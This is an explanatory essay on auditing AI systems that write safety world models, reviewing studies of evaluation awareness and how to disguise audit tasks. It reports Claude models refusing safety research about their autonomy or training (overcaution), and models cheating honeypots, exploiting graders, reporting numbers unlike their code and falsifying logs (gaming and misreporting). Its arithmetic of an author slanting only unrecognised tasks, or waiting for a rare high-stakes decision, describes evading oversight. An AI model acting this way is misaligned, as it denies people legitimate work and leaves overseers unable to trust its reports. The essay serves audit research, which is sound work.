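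The same simulator was much less convincing when the researchers changed the task. In the new scenarios, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had to help monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model. In some scenarios it was working on itself, and the goal might be to make itself less inclined towards self-preservation. Each scenario gave the model ways to do poor work on purpose. All three models could tell these scenarios from real coding sessions, and their explanations often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject.

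The scenarios revealed no sabotage by any of the four models, including GPT-5. An LLM grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people who checked a sample of these found only false alarms. However, the two newest Claude models often refused to help with certain research, such as work that would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, when a researcher asked it to format text describing the scenarios. An auditor whose scenarios touch on the same subjects could lose tasks to such refusals.

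Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would go unnoticed. Since the models could recognise the scenarios when asked, the absence of sabotage is weak evidence of what such a model would do in real work.

The study also illustrates why a model's mentions of a possible test are a poor guide to its ability to recognize one. Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet Opus 4.5 was slightly better at identifying the sabotage scenarios when asked. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

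Petri can also accidentally hide a model's recognition that it is being tested. When the model voices suspicion, the simulator may go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. The final conversation then contains fewer mentions of testing, and Souly and colleagues note that this may partly be because the simulator has found a version in which the suspicion doesn't show. They expect the effect to be small with current models. An auditor who kept rewriting a task until the author stopped mentioning tests would face the same problem, and it would be more serious if she rewrote the task many times.

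### What could give a modelling audit away

Suspicion caused by the task itself doesn't harm an audit if real tasks cause just as much. An AI system that suspects a test whenever it is asked to write a safety model of a sensor unit can't use that suspicion to tell audit tasks from consequential ones. If both are the same kind of task, the system can recognize the audit only from the environment.

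For the sensor example, "the same kind" has to mean similar stakes as well as similar engineering. Each reversed pair compares an AI controller with a conventional one, and the verdict depends on c, the figure for shared failures. Suppose 5% of the author's tasks are audits and all of them have this structure. If only 10% of real tasks have it, an author that notices the structure can raise its estimate that it is being audited from 5% to about 34%. If half of real tasks have it, the estimate rises only to about 10%.

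An auditor of world models is better placed to disguise her tasks than Souly and colleagues were. Real AI systems have probably had few chances to work on their own replacement, so a scenario about it stands out. In a guaranteed-safe system, however, the AI that writes the world models would work on decisions about AI systems all the time. The auditor could also include ordinary tasks with no AI controller, so that the mix of subjects in her audit matches the real work.

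A modelling task's environment includes the documents and their formatting, the reference numbers, the messages from colleagues and the answers to any questions the author asks. If the author only reads a file of documents and returns a model, the auditor has less to fake than Souly and colleagues, who had to simulate a user and a set of working tools. But the author may have more time to examine each document. An author that can search the internet might also notice that the plant doesn't exist.

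### Figures for the newest models

Companies mostly report how often their models mention tests, and these figures vary widely with the test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, citing Anthropic's card, reports that Sonnet 4.5 called out tests or refused to answer about 13% of the time. In the institute's scenarios, the figure was 26.5% to 36.3%. The range is wider for Opus 4.5. The institute's figures for its pre-release version were 12.7% and 17.1%, but *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports nearly 80% in tests by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory. Those tests used fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or its continued operation. A rate from one set of tests is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and an even poorer guide to the rate in modelling tasks.

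Comparisons between models on the same tests are more useful, and most show an increase. OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff, keeping the earlier part of each conversation and generating a new final turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did the same tasks in the same simulation, so the difference must come from the models. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those came from a mix of models. Astra's own rate in real sessions is needed to tell how much of the 9.6% is recognition and how much is general suspicion.

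Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of voiced test awareness in six scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's card reports that Astra voiced awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%, at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given these rates and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess another leading model because the model mentioned tests so often.

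The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where other LLMs generated the output of every tool. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute's near-chance results with the 2025 models may therefore not hold for newer ones, even on ordinary tasks.

Signs of evaluation awareness have mostly increased in Anthropic's models too. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of it in Claude Opus 4.8, which also tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, although the effects on its behaviour seemed modest. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2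 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

Li and colleagues give the clearest figures for Google's models: 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These figures measure how well a model recognizes a test when asked, so they can't be compared with the rates at which Astra or Claude mentions tests. Chow reports that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

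### No figures for scientific or risk modelling

Almost all these results concern chat, coding, cybersecurity or scenarios about AI companies. None of these studies and system cards gives a recognition rate for scientific or risk modelling. The nearest case is probably GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work that Li and colleagues included in their collection. GPT-5.4 almost always took GDPval tasks for practical work when asked about the motivation behind them, but usually said the same transcripts came from a test when asked about their source. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview more often treated any explicit sign of evaluation as decisive.

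An auditor would have to measure recognition on her own tasks. Li and colleagues have published their software, so she could run it on transcripts of her audit tasks and of the author's real work. She would need many of both. With the 86 tasks in 43 reversed pairs and as many real ones, a judge that was guessing could easily score anywhere from 0.41 to 0.59, and the range would be wider if tasks in a pair resemble each other. She therefore could not tell from a score of 0.55 whether the disguise was perfect or slightly flawed.

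She would also have to choose a judge. A copy of the author would probably notice the same clues, but it might hide what it noticed. A model from another company would have less reason to hide anything, but it might miss clues the author would catch. If either judge could reliably pick out the audit tasks, she would know the disguise had failed, but if neither could, she would have only weak evidence that the author couldn't.

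## What happens to the audit when the author recognises some of the tasks?

If the author writes honest world models in the audit tasks it recognises, the auditor measures less slant than the author's real work contains, or none. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI systems sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. But they don't always behave better, and their behaviour can depend more on what they think the test measures than on whether they recognise it.

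### Six models that did worse in the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test at OpenAI and in real use. It covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Infobae reports that the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

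All six models did worse in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas models that behaved well only under observation would have done better. The six had usually noticed the test. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, and 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When they guessed instead that it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. This is presumably because an agent that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick will ignore it.

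These figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because a model that reads a warning carefully may be more likely both to guess correctly and to obey. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also told some agents about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective shifted success rates substantially in opposite directions.

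The gap between the test and real use is less certain, because the researchers could only roughly match test cases to real ones. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret, the models would have done worse even without suspecting a test. OpenAI also made these measurements itself. In November 2026 it agreed to let Transluce, an outside research organisation, spend six weeks reviewing its internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

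Two experiments on other models also suggest that the guess matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its limits. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse a dangerous pour, but it poured after deciding that the test "probably wants the pour done".

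In the same robot tests, the three open models were unsafe less often in runs where they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the runs where it didn't. But suspicion was not randomly assigned, and an obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* concludes that awareness of the test did not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

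Training can also make a model behave worse when it knows it is being tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. But it agreed to such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. This is an extreme case, because the researchers had looked for the worst training tasks they could find. Still, an auditor can't assume that recognising a task always makes an author look better.

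### One sentence that changed Fable 5.2

One recent model cheated much less when told that it was in a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports giving Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task that offers an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence lowered Claude Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

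Fable 5.2 may have responded to the purpose of the test as much as to being tested. A capable model could also learn from the sentence that the benchmark measures behaviour, and guess that cheating would count against it. The result therefore may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, who found that simply mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference.

The evidence is thin, since it comes from one honeypot and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The post originally described Fable 5.2 as very paranoid, but peralice changed the title after a reader's comment raised doubts about that description.

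Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average on peralice's unfinished benchmark of such honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But in some runs it reported slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences materially changed what the solution did. It also exploited a weak grader in a separate programming task. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that it has improved mainly on recognisable honeypots. An author of world models could likewise report one value of c (the share of sensor failures that affect both sensors at once) and use another in the code.

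Anthropic's figures also suggest that awareness of tests affects this model's behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's system card. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits and had another model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

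cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. This matters for an audit of c. If awareness made an author write 3% where it would otherwise have written 2.9%, the auditor could ignore it. If awareness removed the whole slant, 43% would be a serious problem.

### Reasoning about oversight

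Researchers directly manipulated models' awareness of being tested in some earlier experiments. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed this awareness, and fewer when they added it. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites another 2025 experiment in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

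Some of this awareness appears to develop in training without anyone intending it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked OpenAI's o3 model through training meant only to improve its abilities. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that reasoning about how a task is scored may be broadly useful for earning reward. If so, further training could strengthen the habit.

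They worry about a model that behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it. Such a model would behave well in its real work only when it held that belief. But reasoning about oversight did not reliably make o3 behave well. In many of the alignment tests, its rate of bad behaviour stayed high or rose during this training.

One of their tests resembles a reversed pair. The researchers told the model it was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly, while in the other a score below that threshold would block it. As training went on, the model reasoned more about the evaluation, but only in the first version. An auditor therefore can't assume that an author will be equally suspicious of both tasks in a pair, even if she has disguised them equally well.

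In another test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, o3 behaved badly in 95.2% of samples late in this period of training, but the released version did so in 0.7%. Over the same interval, the share of samples in which it reasoned about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers were still trying to find out whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing such reasoning down.

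Such reasoning seems to be rare in real use. OpenAI found and confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's Codex conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures leave out any such reasoning that the models didn't write down.

### The arithmetic of selective honesty

None of these experiments measured slanted assumptions, so nobody knows how much recognition would distort an audit of c. A simple calculation can illustrate the possible effect. It uses the same invented slant and noise as before, with which an auditor needs 69 pairs to catch the author 90% of the time.

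Suppose the author slants c in only a fraction f of the audit tasks and models the rest honestly. The average gap between the approval and retention tasks shrinks by a factor of f, so the number of pairs the auditor needs grows by a factor of 1/f². She needs about 69 pairs at f = 1, 274 at f = 0.5, and 27,400 at f = 0.05. If audits make up 5% of the author's work, 69 pairs can be hidden among about 2,800 tasks, but 27,400 pairs would require about 1.1 million tasks.

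How much the author can slant its real work at a given f depends on how well it can tell the two kinds of task apart. The calculation assumes the following:

- The author gives each task a suspicion score. The scores of audit tasks and of consequential tasks follow bell curves of equal width, and the audit tasks have the higher average.
- The author slants every task below a cut-off by the full amount and models every task above it honestly.
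- The author knows where to put the cut-off to get the f it wants.
- Its suspicion has nothing to do with how much harm a slant would do.

With an AUROC of 0.89, the averages for audit and consequential tasks lie about 1.73 standard deviations apart. To slant only 5% of audit tasks, the author has to put its cut-off 1.645 standard deviations below the audit average. This is 0.09 standard deviations above the consequential average, so the author can slant the roughly 54% of consequential tasks that fall below the cut-off. With an AUROC of 0.62, the averages are only 0.43 standard deviations apart, and the author can slant about 11% of consequential tasks.

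| Share of audit tasks slanted (f) | Pairs needed | Consequential tasks slanted, AUROC 0.89 | AUROC 0.76 | AUROC 0.62 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 274 | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| 20% | about 1,700 | 81% | 56% | 34% |
| 5% | about 27,400 | 54% | 26% | 11% |

The first of these AUROCs is the best score in *EvalDetectBench*, and the last matches the best result in the UK AI Security Institute's coding comparison.

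A disguise can therefore limit the harm even if the audit never catches the author. Suppose the author does 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are audits, and slants no more than 5% of the audits. If it could always tell which tasks were audits, it could slant all 950 consequential tasks and none of the audits. If it recognises audits with an AUROC of 0.89, it slants about 509 consequential tasks, and with an AUROC of 0.62, about 107. This protection works only if the author tries to avoid detection. An author that doesn't try will slant everything, and then 69 pairs will probably be enough to catch it.

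The table is too pessimistic in one respect. Nobody tells the author afterwards which tasks were audits, so it would have trouble finding the right cut-off. If it set the cut-off too high, it would slant more of the audits than it intended and be easier to catch.

In other respects the table may be too optimistic, partly because disguises become less effective over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns, according to Infobae, that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An auditor who measured an AUROC of 0.62 with last year's author could face 0.76 or 0.89 with this year's.

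The bell curves may also be wrong. Suppose the author can't tell 90% of consequential tasks from audits at all, but the other 10% contain something the auditor could never fake. The AUROC is then only 0.55, close to the 0.5 of a perfect disguise, but the author can slant its work on that 10% without ever slanting an audit, and no number of pairs will reveal it. An auditor who knows only the AUROC can't rule this out.

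The author may also be more suspicious of one task in a pair than of the other, as o3 was when it had a reason to do badly. If it slants c in 5% of approval tasks and 50% of retention tasks, the gap depends on the average, 27.5%, and the auditor needs about 900 pairs. Most of the slant she finds will be in the retention tasks, so she could conclude that the author treats the AI controller fairly and is too harsh on the conventional one, when it has been hiding its slant in the approval tasks.

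### What the author can guess from one task

Hsu and Arnesen's results give the auditor some reason for hope. Their models did much better when they knew what the test was about, and a reversed pair makes its purpose hard to guess because each copy of the author sees only one of the two tasks. A suspicious author might think that the auditor is checking its algebra or looking for missing causes of failure. It could then take extra care over those and slant c as usual.

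A wrong guess about what a task tests could also hide the slant by accident. In the earlier example, the slanted author writes 2.5% in the approval task and 3.7% in the retention task. Suppose it suspects that the approval task tests whether it is cautious about AI controllers, and writes 4% to be safe. The auditor then finds 4% and 3.7%, which look even-handed or perhaps slightly biased against AI, although the author still favours the AI controller in its real work.

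However, an author that suspects a test can model honestly without knowing what the test measures. It will then do well whether the auditor is checking its algebra, caution or even-handedness, and it loses nothing because nobody will use the model. Volkswagen's software likewise only had to recognise the emissions test. So the reversed pair gives the auditor little protection against an author that behaves well in every respect whenever it suspects a test.

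An author can respond this way only if it can stop slanting when it wants to. People often can't, because they don't notice their own bias, as the forensic experts' answers suggested. An AI author that has learned a similar habit in training might slant c even in a task it knows to be an audit, because it doesn't regard its choice as a slant. Recognising the task would then do the audit little harm. Fable 5.2 suggests that some models can suppress a bad habit when they learn of a test, but cheating in a honeypot is much more obvious than choosing 2.5% instead of 3%.

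### The rare decision

An author might also have no reason to slant ordinary decisions. Approving one more controller at one more plant may gain it very little, while a decision about who controls a national power grid could matter a great deal. An author that waits for such a decision will behave honestly in ordinary tasks, whether they are audits or have real consequences, without having to recognise any of the audits.

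If the auditor responds by inventing many high-stakes tasks, the author can infer that a task with very high stakes is probably an audit. Suppose one real task in 1,000 has very high stakes, and the auditor makes all 138 tasks in her 69 pairs appear to have them too. If audits are 5% of the author's work, it will see 138 invented high-stakes tasks and only two or three real ones, so a task that appears to have very high stakes is about 98% likely to be an audit.

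The auditor benefits if the author can't tell real high-stakes tasks from invented ones. If the author slants high-stakes tasks, most of the tasks it slants will be audits, and the auditor will probably catch it. If it behaves honestly because it fears an audit, it will also behave honestly when the decision is real.

But the most important decisions are probably the hardest to imitate. A real decision about a national grid would take months, involve many organisations and appear in the news, and the author might work on several stages of it. An invented version would probably be a file of documents and a request for a model. Even if the author treated every such file as a likely audit, it could still recognise the real decision. The small share of consequential tasks with features the auditor can't fake could therefore include the most important ones.

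The problem can arise even if the author never suspects a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model may believe a test is real and still act differently in actual use, because the test doesn't accurately represent that use. In its example, the test has a model design a company's security infrastructure, but the company will later use the model in a different security role. Similarly, an author could sincerely believe that 69 invented plants exist and model them honestly, without revealing what it would do if a whole country's power supply were at stake. It may just respond to a kind of incentive that it has never met before, without having planned to wait for one.

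### What a pass and an alarm are worth

Suppose the auditor runs 69 pairs and initially thinks the author is equally likely to be honest or to have the illustrative slant. An honest author passes 95% of the time. The table shows how much a pass should change her mind, depending on how often a slanted author would slant the audit tasks.

| If a slanted author slants | It passes | Chance that the author is slanted, after a pass |
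| --- | --- | --- |
| Every audit task | 10% of the time | about 9% |
| Half of them | 57% | about 38% |
| One in twenty | 93% | about 49.5% |
| None of them | 95% | 50% |

A pass would be reassuring if the auditor could be sure that the author recognised none of the tasks, but she learns almost nothing from a pass if the author may slant only one audit task in twenty. She can't tell from the pass which case applies, so she needs separate evidence about how well the disguise worked. Even if the disguise were perfect, the audit would not test the rare decision.

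Anthropic accepts a similar limit on its own tests. In its 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe, which would weaken the evidence from behavioural tests. Anthropic says it will therefore keep parallel lines of argument for safety. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, goes further and argues that conclusions drawn from evaluations are not valid without measures against evaluation awareness.

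An alarm is stronger evidence than a pass. If the reversal is valid, the auditor mainly has to rule out chance. With 69 pairs, an honest author would produce a gap as large as the full illustrative slant less than twice in 1,000 audits. A gap that barely sets off the alarm is weaker evidence, and the auditor should confirm it with new pairs.

An audit that raises an alarm may also understate the problem. If the author models honestly whenever it suspects an audit, the auditor measures a smaller gap than the one in the author's real work. If the author can tell audit tasks from consequential ones with an AUROC of 0.89 and slants half of its audit tasks, it slants 96% of its consequential ones, so its average slant in real work is nearly twice what the auditor measures.

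The exceptions are authors that behave worse under test, like Hsu and Arnesen's models or the version of Claude that Anthropic trained to cheat. An author might decide that the auditor wants the AI controller approved, and lower c to please her. If it wouldn't do this in real work, the gap would overstate its usual slant. But it would still have changed a safety assumption to get a result it thought someone wanted, and real clients often want a particular result too.

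## Can audit tasks be made to look like real work?

Passing an audit is stronger evidence when the task is better disguised, and the best disguises so far start from real work. When researchers replay a real conversation and replace only its end, models label it a test about as rarely as they do real use. The newest models usually recognize a test if researchers invented the whole scenario. A reversed pair falls somewhere in between, because the auditor starts with a real request but has to change it.

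### What gives a modelling task away

Neat handwriting and consecutive case numbers gave away many of Houston's fake cases. Modelling tasks have their own clues, and removing them has drawbacks.

| What the author could notice | What the auditor can do | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plant doesn't exist outside the task | Borrow a real plant's documents | The owner's permission, and the risk that the author already knows the plant |
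| The data are too clean | Use a real failure log, with its gaps and typing errors | Little, if she has access to past work |
| A reversed fact contradicts public records | Reverse only facts that were never public | She can't use well-known plants or decisions |
| Two requests are nearly identical | Send them to separate copies and keep both out of the author's notes | The author works without some of its memory |
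| Nobody answers questions or asks for changes | Have an LLM play the client, using records of real exchanges | Access to the records, and time to check the replies |
| The verdict always turns on one disputed number | Add audit tasks whose verdict isn't close | Many more runs |

Models do notice invented details. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, remarked that a made-up file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". An invented plant contains dozens of such details, including part numbers, postcodes and supplier names. The auditor could cut off the author's internet access so that it can't look them up, but she would have to do the same during the author's real work, or the missing connection would be a clue that the task is an audit.

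An author might also realise that a plant is invented without concluding that the task is a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) counts these two kinds of awareness separately because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in real use, while one that recognises an alignment test may behave better. Most of the models stated more often that the simulated services were real than that they were simulated, but GPT-6 Astra did not. Many transcripts contained both statements.

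The clue in the last row of the table comes from the design of the audit. A slant in c, the figure for shared sensor failures, can change only a close verdict, so every useful audit task has a close verdict. The auditor can't remove this clue, but she can dilute it by adding tasks whose verdicts aren't close. If one real task in four has a close verdict, she would have to add 414 of these to the 138 tasks in her 69 pairs to match that mix, and she would learn almost nothing about the slant from the extra runs.

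### Replaying real requests

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation avoids most of these clues by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
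2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued.
4. The researchers fix their grading method and count each kind of misbehaviour, which gives a prediction of its rate after release.
5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues checked whether the replays looked like tests by giving complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The researchers also counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test or considered how someone might be overseeing it. On all three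 measures, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use.

The traditional tests were easy to spot. The copies' reasoning mostly cited exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py", which nobody had tried to disguise. Comparing replays with real use is more informative, but the conditions were favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new author replaying its predecessor's work would see earlier replies written in a different style from its own. The match between replays and real use may also not hold for newer models, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed far more awareness of being tested in OpenAI's replayed coding sessions than the original sessions contained.

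OpenAI has checked replay's predictions against real behaviour, which has been done for few other disguises. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and for that model, assuming no change from the previous one was about as accurate overall. An auditor of world models could not make this check, because a slant doesn't show in a single world model from real use the way disallowed content shows in a real conversation.

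Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because a new model may run a command that the old one never ran. Letting it act on live systems would risk the very harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another LLM invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated endings of a session in random order and had to pick the real one. With no extra help for the simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge was guessing. Each kind of help has an equivalent in a modelling task:

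| Help for the simulator | Equivalent in a modelling task |
| --- | --- |
| The original session, so that the same command gets the same result | The client's answers to the original author |
| The code as it stood on the day | The plant's files as they stood on the day |
| A searchable collection of past commands and results | Other authors' questions and the replies they got |
| Read-only access to online services | Read-only access to failure-rate databases |

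The 49.5% figure is probably close to a best case. The researchers improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, although they also strengthened the judge. A newer model might detect what GPT-5.4 missed.

All this requires private records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll tested how well an outside auditor could use the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were useful for ordinary chat, but for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An outside auditor of world models would probably do no better, since companies rarely publish their requests for safety models.

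### Inventing the whole scenario

An auditor without suitable records has to invent her tasks. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make invented scenarios more convincing, using the Petri simulator, which works from a short instruction. Their main measure was the realism win rate, which is how often a copy of the tested model picks a simulated transcript as more realistic than a real one. A win rate of 50% means the copy can't tell them apart.

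Their general technique, critique refinement, works on one message or tool response at a time. The simulator writes a draft. A copy of the tested model reads the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use, and the simulator rewrites it. Another copy then chooses the more convincing version. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of refinement, and the four results were compared in a knockout contest. The winner became the next message in the scenario.

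| Tested model | Win rate with ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

If a judge rates each transcript separately and picks the one with the higher rating, a win rate of 7% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, an author that slanted only 5% of such audit tasks could slant about 67% of its consequential tasks. If the win rate were 26%, the same author could slant about 23% of its consequential tasks.

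These win rates are low partly because many of the scenarios are as unusual as a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market, and the judges compared them with real chats and coding sessions. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also took the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, had the simulator invent the rest, and compared each result with its original. Even then, the better of their techniques won less than 20% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

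These models identified the simulation more than 80% of the time. In the UK AI Security Institute's similar comparison, the best of the 2025 models reached 62%. The two experiments used different simulators and different real sessions, but the earlier result now seems a poor guide to what current models can do.

Judges could spot an invented session more easily when they compared it with its original. When they compared each invented session with all 50 real ones rather than only its original, critique refinement won 33.1% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 and 27.1% on Opus 4.8. An author whose notes contained the original of a replayed task would have the same advantage.

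Critique refinement was much better at stopping models from mentioning tests than at stopping them from identifying tests. With an earlier version of the technique, Opus 4.7's average score for voiced suspicion fell from 19% to less than 1%, but the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so the model could still identify the test nearly nine times in ten. Anthropic made an earlier round of improvements to Petri by hand to reduce voiced suspicion. An auditor who measured only voiced suspicion could stop improving the task's disguise far too early.

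The researchers' other technique runs the tested model inside the software it normally works in. In ordinary Petri, the simulator generates the model's standing instructions and tools. With this technique, according to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the model gets the real instructions and tool definitions of products such as Claude Code, and the simulator talks to it as a user would. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% on Opus 4.8 and from 0.1% to 3% on GPT-5.5. Adding critique refinement raised the rate on GPT-5.5 to 9%.

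An auditor should copy this arrangement anyway, because running audit tasks in the author's usual software takes very little effort. Real materials helped even more in an experiment reported in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026). The researchers gave the simulator real instructions, tool definitions and code for tests of whether models cheat on coding tasks. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the models cheated about as often as before.

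Better wording alone is unlikely to be enough. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a tool that made individual messages more convincing without making whole audits more realistic. The remaining problems were how the story unfolded and the harmful scenario. A request for a sensor model is harmless, which should help, but the task could still look contrived if every document leads to one disputed number.

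### Why replay did so much better

In OpenAI's chat replays, the model read only a real conversation and wrote a new reply, whereas everything the model read in Petri was invented. This is probably the main reason for the difference in results, although the two teams also tested different models and mostly used different measures.

Lim and Neo tested audits that begin with real coding sessions. They took 100 public sessions and cut each one off at a natural point. An LLM then played the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges, steering towards a situation such as a locked file that the model needed to edit. A judge compared some of the results with 30 other real sessions. The continued sessions had a win rate of 42%, almost the same as the 43% for the real sessions they came from. Petri had a win rate of 29% with the same situations but no real beginning.

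So a judge can miss an invented ending that follows a real beginning, at least when the judge is DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper model than the ones being tested. The comparison used only ten original sessions, and the genuine work in each transcript may have made the invented part harder to notice. The tested models raised the possibility of a test in only 5 of 900 runs, and none said outright that it was being tested.

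### Reversing a real request

Suppose a plant once asked for a model of the sealed sensor unit in its proposed AI controller. The auditor can reuse this request unchanged as an approval task. For the retention task, she has to edit the request, the drawing labels and the emails about the decision so that the unit belongs to the conventional controller. If she misses one mention of the AI controller, the documents will contradict each other.

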